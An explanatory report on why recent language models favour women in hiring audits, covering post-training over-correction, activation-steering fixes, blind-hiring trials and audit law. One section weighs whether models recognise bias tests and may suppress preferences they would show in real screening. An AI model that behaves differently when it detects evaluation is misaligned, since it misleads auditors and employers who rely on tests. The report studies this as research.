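If a redacted résumé contains no useful clue, a model might still assume that the applicant is a man or a woman. The evidence on such defaults is mixed. *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down* (Maier, 2026) describes experiments by Raluca Alexandra Fulgu and Valerio Capraro in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o read short, childlike sentences and consistently attributed even masculine-coded ones to female authors. In the study by Bano and colleagues, however, GPT-4's pictures of neutral software engineers showed only men.

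As in Havinga's test, the results depend heavily on whether a model is allowed to answer that it can't tell. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify candidates' racial or ethnic group, the models recognized only 8 percent of the White versions as White, mostly because they said they couldn't tell.

Even a strong assumption cannot by itself favor women in a fully redacted pool. The leakage formula covers a model that guesses equally well for women and men. More generally, let q_w be the chance that the model takes a woman's application for a woman's, and q_m the chance that it takes a man's application for a woman's. If D is again the direct effect, the model's guesses leave this gap:

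gap = D(q_w − q_m)

If the model treats every anonymous applicant as a woman, both probabilities are 1 and the result is zero, meaning that women and men receive the same benefit. The result is also zero if the model treats applicants as women 70 percent of the time, regardless of what their applications contain.

A gap appears only when the model guesses "woman" more often for women's applications than for men's. The sex it assumes most often can therefore be a misleading guide to which sex it favors. Suppose that, in a balanced pool, it recognizes 30 percent of the women and mistakes 5 percent of the men for women. It then assumes that more than four in five applicants are men, but with D = 0.16, women still gain 0.16 × (0.30 − 0.05), or 4 percentage points. A model that attributes nearly every application to a woman may favor neither sex, because it makes that guess at nearly the same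 rate for men and women.

Assuming that every candidate has the same gender could still change how a model scores the rest of the application. For example, a model might treat all the candidates as women and deduct half a point for assertive wording that it would accept from a man. If 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women write assertively, men lose 0.3 points on average and women lose 0.2, so women gain 0.1 points relative to men. If both groups wrote assertively equally often, the deduction would lower their average scores by the same amount.

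## Why recent models prefer women

The usual explanation for the preference for women is over-correction. On this view, language models learned to favor men from human-written text, and developers then pushed them past parity by training them to be fair. Hoffstedde and colleagues mention this as one proposed explanation for the results of earlier audits in English.

If this claim is right, models should favor men before the fairness training, move toward women during it and favor women afterward. There is good evidence that training moves models toward women, but much weaker evidence that they start out favoring men in hiring.

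### How training could overshoot

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly.

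This process may push a model past parity. If raters noticed unfairness to women four times as often as equally serious unfairness to men, an error against a woman would be penalized four times as heavily on average. If training could not eliminate errors, it would minimize the total penalty by shifting the model's judgments until four out of five errors favored women. These numbers are invented, but any such imbalance would have a similar effect.

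Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, observed a model overshoot parity within a single training run, though for race rather than gender. They asked a 175-billion-parameter model whether to admit a student to a law school course, changing only the student's race. When the prompt also told the model to be unbiased, it reached parity after about 600 steps of RLHF, and with further training it favored Black students over white ones. Without that instruction, RLHF reduced the disadvantage for Black students but never eliminated it.

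The same study offers less support for over-correction on gender. RLHF did not significantly change how closely the model's choice of pronouns for an occupation followed the share of women who work in it.

### Thirteen models from three years

Gao and colleagues compared older and newer models, testing each on 48,048 matched pairs using real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. The table shows women's interview rate minus men's, and Black candidates' rate minus White candidates', in percentage points. An asterisk marks gaps that were not statistically significant.

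| Model | Release | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | −1.92 | −2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | +5.80 | +0.35* |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | +1.85 | +0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | +0.84 | +3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | +0.53 | +0.16* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | +0.03* | +0.37 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | +0.68 | +0.16* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | +2.12 | +1.04 |
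| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | +0.41 | +0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | +0.63 | +1.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.11* | +0.14* |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | +0.18 | +0.67 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | +0.67 | +1.60 |

(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

GPT-3.5-turbo favored men, ten of the twelve later models favored women, and the other two showed no gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past parity and then brought them closer to it as developers' methods improved. OpenAI's models fit this account, moving from −1.92 to +1.85 and then to roughly zero.

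Over-correction in post-training could produce this table, but so could the models' differences in pretraining text, size and developer. OpenAI had already trained the early period's only model, GPT-3.5-turbo, on human preferences, so its results do not show how a model behaves before such training. Other audits, including those by Gaebler et al. and An et al., found that GPT-3.5 favored women.

Gao and colleagues also report that the race and gender gaps are positively correlated across models, as they would be if one kind of training shifted both. The correlation in the table is about 0.31, but it falls to about −0.07 among the twelve models other than GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women and no significant race gap, while Llama-3.1-8B had the largest preference for Black candidates and only a modest one for women. Most later models favor both groups,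 but the strength of one preference barely predicts the strength of the other.

GLM-5.1 is the newest model in this audit, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Hoffstedde and colleagues tested, is the newest Claude model in the hiring audits discussed here. None of these audits covers a frontier model from late 2026. Those models may have little preference left if the gap has been shrinking, as the OpenAI results suggest, but three models are too few to support that conclusion.

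### The same models before and after post-training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, each consisting of a base model and its post-trained version. This held the pretraining text and model size constant within each pair. They generated résumés for 177 US occupations and added a block stating each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications.

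The researchers used a logistic regression to estimate how much each attribute influenced the choice:

log(P(choose i) / P(choose j)) = b₁ × (difference in attribute 1) + b₂ × (difference in attribute 2) + …

A weight b of zero means that the attribute makes no difference. The next table shows the weights before and after post-training.

| Attribute | Base models | Post-trained models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
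| Woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| General skills | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| Grade point average | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |

If a woman and a man were otherwise identical, the base models would choose the woman about 50.6 percent of the time and the post-trained models about 53.2 percent. Post-training therefore made a small existing preference for women roughly five times as strong.

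Much of that increase might come from models choosing more consistently and have nothing to do with fairness. Base models are poor at following instructions and choose almost at random, which keeps every weight small. When a model chooses more consistently, the weights grow for everything that already influenced its choices, including gender. If the weight on being a woman had grown only as fast as the weights on the qualifications, it would have reached between 0.085 and 0.115, most of the way to the actual 0.126. Being a woman was worth about as much as 0.27 years of work experience before post-training and 0.32 years afterward.

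An older result also supports this. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the gender biases of large RLHF models closely resembled those of the underlying language models at a lower temperature. Lowering the temperature makes a model's choices more consistent.

The results for individual occupations are harder to explain by greater consistency. At average pay and employment, the base models had essentially no preference in the occupations with the fewest women (−0.002) and favored women in those with the most (+0.052). Greater consistency alone should have left the first figure near zero and roughly quadrupled the second. Instead, post-training raised the first to about 0.109 and the second to about 0.146. It seems to have added a preference for women in nearly every kind of job, including those where the base models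 had none.

This is the best evidence that post-training itself creates a preference for women. The size of that preference varies with the résumé. In the post-trained versions of the matched models, it fell from about 0.149 to 0.080 when the résumé listed no work experience. Wang, Shen and Thaler also found that post-training made models reward the same general skills more when the candidate was a woman.

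The researchers looked for a cause in the post-training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their study whose developers publish all of it. About 110,000 of its 2.15 million fine-tuning examples concern safety. Of those, 5.8 percent mention gender, and some argue for women's equal standing. The researchers also switched a candidate's stated gender from male to female and measured how this changed the model's internal calculations. In the later stages of the 32-billion-parameter model, post-training increased how strongly the switch favored choosing the candidate. These findings are consistent with fairness examples causing the preference, but testing this properly would require retraining the model without those examples.

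*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) made a similar comparison with ten models from ten developers, all released in 2025 or later. It covered 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree and signaled gender only through names. Post-training moved callbacks toward women by a little over 1 percentage point, or about half a point without Nvidia's Nemotron, which was an outlier. The equivalent shift in the study by Wang, Shen and Thaler was about 2.5 points for evenly matched candidates. Gender may have had more influence in that study because it was stated outright.

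Bone and colleagues found a larger shift against older applicants, whom post-trained models were 3.6 percent less likely to call back. In the Olmo models, this shift arose during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that most improved their ability to choose candidates by qualifications. Developers probably did not want this bias, so post-training can change how a model treats a group by accident, perhaps by teaching it what a strong candidate looks like. The shift toward women could be partly accidental too.

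*How far can bias go?* (2024) examined how often an earlier Olmo model represented women in various occupations. The base model underrepresented women in most of them, much like its pretraining text, while the final post-trained version overrepresented them. The paper suggests that a more balanced mix of women and men in the fine-tuning data may be responsible. This closely matches the over-correction account, but the model was generating text about workers rather than choosing whom to hire.

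### When anti-bias prompts fail

If post-training taught models to favor women, an employer may not be able to cancel the preference with an instruction. The neutrality instruction in the Japanese experiment had little effect, and Karvonen and Marks found the preference with realistic prompts despite instructions not to discriminate.

Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement on fair hiring. The simple version of the prompt otherwise contained little more than the résumé and the request for a decision, while the realistic version added details about the company, including text from its careers page. The table shows the gender gap in interview rates for four open models, averaged over the four instructions, with Meta as the company. The last column shows the gap after the researchers altered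 the models' internal calculations, as described below.

| Model | Simple prompt | Meta's details added | Meta's details, gender and race signals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | +6.8 | +2.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | +0.9 | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.2 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.5 |

Among the commercial models, adding Meta's details raised the gap from 1.1 to 4.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4, from 0.7 to 2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 3.8 to 6.1 for GPT-4o. The race gaps were often larger, and clear gaps produced by the added context always favored Black or female candidates. In one of the most striking results, Gemini selected 49.6 percent of the women and 35.6 percent of the men when asked to reason briefly and accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. That prompt also included the longest instruction, which warns against favoring any group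 "regardless of direction".

Meta's page included language about diversity, which might have encouraged the models to favor women. But when Karvonen and Marks deleted that language, gaps of similar size remained. Part of the increase may come from the models accepting fewer candidates. Mistral accepted 87 percent with the simple prompt and 40 percent with Meta's details, so more candidates were close to the cutoff, where a small preference can change the decision. But if the underlying preference stayed constant, this would only about double the gap, and Mistral did not favor women with the simple prompt.

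Other experiments suggest that a fairness prompt can strengthen a preference. Gerszberg and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women as men under one of the prompts meant to reduce bias. Ganguli and colleagues saw a similar overshoot when they told their model to be unbiased.

### Removing gender from the model's calculations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the models from using gender at all. As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and updates the list in a series of layers. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that moving an activation along the direction makes the text seem, for example, more female or more male to the model. The method has four steps, which the researchers carried out separately for each layer:

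1. They ran the model on invented texts about women and men and averaged the activations for each group, giving r_w and r_m.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length one. This gave the gender direction, u.
3. They measured how far each group's average lay along u and took the midpoint, b = ½(r_w·u + r_m·u).
4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

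Suppose the texts about women average 3 along the gender direction and the texts about men average 1. The midpoint is 2, so activations at 2.7 and 1.2 both move to 2, while their components at right angles to the gender direction stay the same. The researchers did the same for race. They chose the midpoint because setting the value to zero severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

The average gender gap fell to 2.4 points or less in all four models, but larger gaps remained with some instructions. Gemma-3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 points with another. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the models and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

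The change also affected how many people got interviews. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate with Meta's details rose 13.5 points, from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but raising every group to the rate of the most favored one would have added only about 6 or 7 points, so the method must have altered something else as well. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which employers who use a commercial model over the internet do not have.

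The experiment shows that much of the gap depends on the model's internal representation of gender or race, but not whether pretraining or post-training linked that representation to a preference.

### Pretraining text and occupational stereotypes

The first rival explanation is that the preference for women comes from pretraining. The small preference in the base models supports this. Wang, Shen and Thaler cite a meta-analysis of 169 experiments in which human employers gave women about 4 percent more positive responses than equally qualified men, so text about hiring need not teach a model to favor men. But pretraining cannot explain why the preference grows when only the post-training changes, or why it appears in male-dominated jobs where the base models had none.

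Occupational stereotypes are a second possible explanation. Rozado found that models favored women more in occupations that already employ many of them, and *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2022) reports that post-trained models were more likely than base models to predict a woman for female-dominated jobs. It found no equally clear trend for male-dominated jobs. A change concentrated in female-dominated jobs would raise the average preference for women without any general attempt to favor them.

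Stereotypes alone, however, should make models favor men for jobs held mostly by men. The post-trained models in the study by Wang, Shen and Thaler favored women even in the occupations with the fewest women, and their preference was only about a third stronger in the occupations with the most women. The preference for women also grew with pay, whereas a stereotype about high-status work should make it shrink.

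The preference extends beyond hiring. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that proposes biases, edits applications to test them and keeps those that the model rarely mentions in its reasoning. They applied it to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. All 22 gender biases it detected favored women, and the eleven in hiring ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points. Some of these overlap because the system tested gender in several ways. The hiring résumés also came from Karvonen and Marks. Still, a stereotype about nurses or truck drivers cannot explain a preference in lending. Arcuschin and colleagues treat over-correction as a hypothesis that their results do not test.

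### Could the models be recognizing a bias test?

A third rival explanation is that models favor women mainly when a prompt looks like a test of gender bias. Many such tests are public and are probably in the training data, along with discussions of the right answers.

*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) examined how making a prompt look like a test changes the pronouns that six models use. The prompts described people by physical attributes, such as long hair or a mustache. Different versions mentioned gender, contained an explicit instruction, did both, or did neither. The study measured the change between two versions as half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares of "he", "she" and "they", which ranges from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. For example, if the shares are 60, 25 and 15 percent in one version and 20, 30 and 50 percent in the other,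 the change is ½(0.40 + 0.05 + 0.35), or 0.40.

Most models averaged about 0.5, so small edits had large effects. Prompts that looked more like bias tests produced more "they" and less "he", while the change in "she" varied between models. Gao and Kreiss then made minor changes to the prompts of two published bias tests, and the measured bias shifted significantly and sometimes reversed. A model may have learned that text about gender bias uses different pronouns from other text. Gao and Kreiss do not claim that the models know they are being tested.

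This is a good reason to distrust an audit that uses only one prompt, but it is weaker evidence about hiring, because using "they" instead of "he" is not the same as choosing a woman over a man. Llama-3.1-8B was also the model least affected by mentions of gender, yet it favored women by 0.84 points in the thirteen-model audit.

The results of Karvonen and Marks are stronger evidence against this explanation. Their simple prompts looked more like a standard bias test than their realistic prompts, which resembled an employer's. If models favored women because they detected a test, the gap should have been larger with the simple prompts, but it was smaller in all seven models. Models that detect a test may instead suppress a preference that they would show in real hiring.

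### What each explanation predicts when gender is hidden

The explanations differ most in what they predict for redacted applications:

| Source of the preference | Expected gap when gender is hidden |
|---|---|
| Over-correction | Women keep an advantage only to the extent that the model infers their gender and treats it like a stated one |
| Pretraining text | Either sex may lead, depending on whose wording and activities the model associates with good candidates |
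| Occupational stereotypes | Women lead in jobs associated with women and men lead in jobs associated with men, if the model can infer gender |
| Recognition of a bias test | The preference for women mostly disappears, even if hobbies or wording still reveal gender |

Karvonen and Marks provide some evidence on inferred traits, although only for race. They removed names from résumés and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. Gemma-3 12B favored candidates from the historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. They then removed the model's race direction, which they had found using texts with explicit racial cues, and the model favored candidates from the mostly White colleges by about 2 points. The model therefore seems to represent inferred race much as it represents stated race. If gender works the same way, over-correction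 should still help women whose applications reveal their gender.

In the Singapore experiment by Tan and colleagues, résumés with male-coded hobbies and activities ranked higher, which suggests that over-correction does not fully explain what happens after redaction.

Researchers could directly test how post-training changes the proxy effect by giving base and post-trained versions of the same model redacted applications from real women and men. Wang, Shen and Thaler always stated the candidate's gender, and Bone and colleagues always included a name, so their results show only how post-training changes the direct effect of gender.

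## Blind hiring by people and AI screening in use

Employers hid applicants' identities from human recruiters years before anyone hid them from language models. In trials of this practice, anonymity helped women where recruiters had been biased against them and hurt women where recruiters had been favoring them. There is much less evidence from AI screening of real applicants, and it shows no general advantage for women once gender is hidden.

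### Trials with human recruiters

From October 2004 to June 2006, two districts of the city government in Gothenburg, Sweden, concealed applicants' gender and origin from hiring managers. *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2007) compares these districts with a third that kept ordinary applications. The data covered 3,529 applicants for 109 openings, many of them in preschools, schools, social services and health care. Applicants for the anonymous jobs described their education and experience on a form that left out even the name of their school. Managers used the forms to choose whom to interview and only then received the full applications.

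With ordinary applications, women were 6.0 percentage points less likely than comparable men to be offered an interview. With anonymous applications, they were 2.8 points more likely, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The shift of almost 9 points is large, given that only about one applicant in five got an interview. Åslund and Nordström Skans conclude that anonymity removed a disadvantage women faced when managers could see their gender. The right kind of education also counted for more when applications were anonymous.

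The gender gap in job offers moved further, from 3.8 points against women to 2.9 points in their favor, and both gaps were statistically significant. Managers made the offers after meeting the candidates, so they knew who was a woman, and this apparent reversal is therefore different from one under full redaction, which no experiment with language models has shown. The data also contain only 167 offers, and the districts had volunteered for the trial, so some of the difference may reflect the managers rather than the forms.

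In Australia, hiding gender had the opposite effect. Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Going blind to see more clearly*, asked more than 2,100 public servants from 14 agencies to shortlist five of 16 invented candidates for a senior job. Each official saw one of three versions of the CVs, chosen at random: with numbers instead of names, with names, or with the same names switched to the other gender, so that Gary Richards became Wendy Richards. A CV was 2.9 percent more likely to be shortlisted with a woman's name than with a number, and 3.2 percent less likely with a man's name.

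The average chance of being shortlisted was 5 in 16, or about 31 percent. If the percentages are relative changes, as the wording suggests, a woman's name raised that chance to about 32 percent and a man's lowered it to about 30. The numbered CVs fell almost exactly in the middle, which the design made nearly inevitable. Officials who saw names chose five people from eight women and eight men, so women could gain places only if men lost them. The trial therefore cannot show whether officials were rewarding women or penalizing men.

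Hiscox and colleagues describe the result as a subtle form of affirmative action. Women made up 59 percent of the public service in 2016 but only 43 percent of its senior executives, and the service had announced a strategy to change this. Human resources staff were 9 percent more likely to shortlist women when they could see candidates' gender. The exercise was hypothetical and participants knew they were in a study, but excluding the few who guessed its purpose did not change the results.

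*Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review by the German labor research institute IZA, describes a similar result from a small randomized experiment with economists applying for postdoctoral jobs in Europe. Anonymity lowered women's chances of an interview because it stopped recruiters from favoring the underrepresented gender.

In the best-known surprising result, from a French trial, anonymous résumés widened the gap in interview rates between minority candidates and others. The public employment service invited firms with more than 50 employees to take part, and 1,005 agreed. It then randomly assigned job postings to receive either ordinary résumés or résumés without the name, address, gender, age, photograph and family details. According to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such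 trials, minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview with ordinary résumés and 13 points less likely with anonymous ones. The summary gives no separate result for women. France abandoned the policy in 2015.

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) offers two explanations. Participation was voluntary, and the firms that joined already treated minority candidates better than the firms that declined. Anonymity also stopped recruiters from making allowances. A recruiter who knows that a candidate comes from a poor neighborhood may overlook an employment gap that would otherwise count against them.

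Removing names could also hurt women. Suppose a recruiter or a model deducts one point for a two-year career gap, but only 0.4 points under a woman's name, on the assumption that she was raising a child. If 30 percent of women and 10 percent of men have such a gap, women lose an average of 0.12 points with names visible and 0.30 without them, while men lose 0.10 either way. A standard matched-pair audit would miss this effect because it gives women and men the same career gaps.

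### How far the comparison with language models goes

Hiding a candidate's name removes any advantage or penalty it carried, whether a person or a model reads the application. IZA therefore advises first finding out whether recruiters discriminate against a group, favor it or treat everyone alike. Most recent models tend to favor women, like the Australian officials and unlike the Gothenburg managers, so redaction should usually remove a small advantage for women.

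However, the reasons for the preference may differ between people and models. The officials may have been following their employer's published policy, which the employer could change. A model's preference comes from training by another company, and the neutrality instructions tested so far have done little to remove it. Human reviewers also vary, and some Australian agencies showed no significant preference for women, whereas a model that favors women may do so for every employer that uses it.

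The trials in Gothenburg and France also followed candidates past the anonymous stage, to job offers or hiring. In Gothenburg, applicants of non-Western origin gained about 8 points at the interview stage but nothing in job offers. When a language model only draws up the shortlist, the people who interview those candidates will see their gender, and their preferences may cancel or add to the model's. Experiments that stop at a model's score cannot show whether its effect on women would persist through to job offers.

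Models are much easier to study than people in one respect, because an employer can run the same model on the named and redacted versions of every application. But there appears to be no public field data comparing the same LLM screener with and without redaction. In the nearest test, Gaebler and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on past teaching applications, and the results did not affect any hiring decisions.

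### The four-fifths rule

Studies of real screening systems usually report a ratio of selection rates instead of a gap in percentage points. This follows US guidelines on employment discrimination, which divide a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates suggests adverse impact, meaning a disparity large enough to justify scrutiny. When names were visible, the models Rozado tested chose women in 56.9 percent of decisions and men in 43.1 percent. That is a ratio of 0.76, which is below the guideline, with men as the disadvantaged group. This comparison is only an illustration, because the models had to choose one of two evenly matched candidates each time and the figures are not the selection rates of any employer.

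Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, also require the difference to be statistically significant. They use a z-test, which divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The difference counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. At rates of 56.9 and 43.1 percent, z is about 1.4 with 50 women and 50 men and about 6.2 with 1,000 of each. A small employer's ratio of selection rates could fall well below 0.8 by chance.

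The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. If women's scores average a tenth of a standard deviation above men's and both follow a bell curve, selecting everyone above the median gives a ratio of about 0.92. With the same scores, selecting only the top 5 percent gives about 0.81.

### Real applications with personal details masked

The most relevant public data come from *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, which tested nine language models on roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. Software removed names, locations and contact details before the models scored each résumé against the job description. Candidates had reported their own gender or race, which the researchers used only to evaluate the results.

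All four authors work for Eightfold.ai and compare the language models with the company's own hiring model, Match Score. They therefore have a commercial interest in the conclusion that employers should not rely on general-purpose models alone. That conclusion rests on accuracy and race more than on gender. The language models' gender ratios ranged from 0.850 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.997 for GPT-4o, so all nine passed the four-fifths test. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3-mini, came closer to parity than Match Score, whose ratio was 0.933.

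These ratios do not show which gender had the higher selection rate, because the study always divides the lower rate by the higher one. It gives separate rates for women and men for only three models. The next table shows the women's selection rate minus the men's, in percentage points.

| Candidates | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Match Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All who reported gender | +0.2 | −4.0 | +4.3 |
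| Asian | −2.6 | −4.4 | −2.0 |
| Black | +4.3 | −4.4 | +4.0 |
| Hispanic | +5.1 | −4.2 | +5.8 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | +3.2 | −6.4 | +6.4 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | −2.0 | −8.8 | +4.6 |
| Two or more races | +4.2 | −2.8 | +4.2 |
| White | +4.1 | −2.6 | +5.2 |

Llama 4 Maverick selected men more often in every racial group. GPT-4o selected women more often in five of the seven groups, yet its overall rates for men and women were almost equal. The mix of applicants may explain GPT-4o's overall result. It selected Asian men at the highest rate, which would have raised the average for men if a large share of the male applicants were Asian. Some of the differences could be due to chance, especially in the smaller groups.

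These are real applicants, so the gaps combine any bias with differences in qualifications and in the jobs people applied for. The researchers knew which candidates had gone on to an interview, an offer or a job, but they did not use this to compare equally successful women and men. They also did not score the résumés with names attached, so the data cannot show whether masking changed anything.

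The cutoff was also generous. Any candidate who scored at or above the model's median counted as selected, and because many scores were tied, GPT-4o selected about 68 percent of candidates. An employer that interviews only the top few could see quite different ratios.

### When pooling hides a disparity

Bommasani and colleagues had data on a much larger set of decisions, from a tool in use. The hiring company pymetrics scored applicants on online games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The tool was not a language model and did not read résumés.

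The main text reports adverse impact only by race, although nearly half the applicants had said they were male or female. The authors' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives no gender results either. The study is still relevant to redaction because disparities remained even though the games did not openly contain demographic information and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

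Across all positions, the tool recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten. These positions received 26 percent of the applications from Black applicants.

Gender could produce the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for nursing jobs, and the same numbers apply for truck-driving jobs. A model recommends 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men for nursing, and the reverse for driving. The ratio of the lower recommendation rate to the higher is 0.67 for each job but 1.0 when the jobs are pooled. The November 2026 PNAS study found this kind of pattern in language models, though with much smaller gaps.

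Employers that use the same vendor can also end up rejecting the same people. Of the people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4 percent were not recommended for any, more than expected if the decisions were independent. A popular language model could similarly spread one preference across many employers, although nobody has measured this for gender.

### Legal rules in New York and the European Union

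New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the ratios compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers must publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

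The city's guidance allows a vendor to supply data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that its worked example appears to combine all the data in one calculation. An audit could therefore miss disparities like the one in the nursing and driving example. The law has also had limited effect because employers have some discretion over whether it applies to them.

US federal law treats adverse impact as grounds for investigation, not as proof that an employer broke the law. A 2025 executive order called this approach into question, and Bommasani and colleagues write that the order's effect on policy remains unclear.

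The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, check training data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Employers must assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants they are using it. The Act does not set a four-fifths threshold or require redaction.

Bommasani and colleagues say these duties begin on 2 August 2026, the date in the Act's original timetable. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring systems until as late as December 2027. Whether they already apply to employers depends on the outcome of that proposal.

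### Why redaction does not remove the need for gender data

An employer that hides gender from a model still has to know each candidate's gender to calculate any of these ratios. Without that information, the employer cannot tell whether hobbies or wording still create a gap between women and men, or whether refusals like GPT-4o's in the Japanese experiment affect one gender more.

To keep gender data separate from applications, an employer can ask applicants for their gender on a voluntary form, store the answers under an applicant number and give the model only the redacted application. An auditor can then match the answers to the decisions, as the Eightfold researchers did. Guessing applicants' gender instead could hide a real gender gap in the decisions.

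Voluntary forms also leave gaps in demographic data. In the pymetrics data, 52 percent of applicants had no recorded gender, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics collected it. Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions where fewer than 30 people had reported their race. Applied to gender, the same minimum would exclude a job with 50 applicants if half left the question blank.
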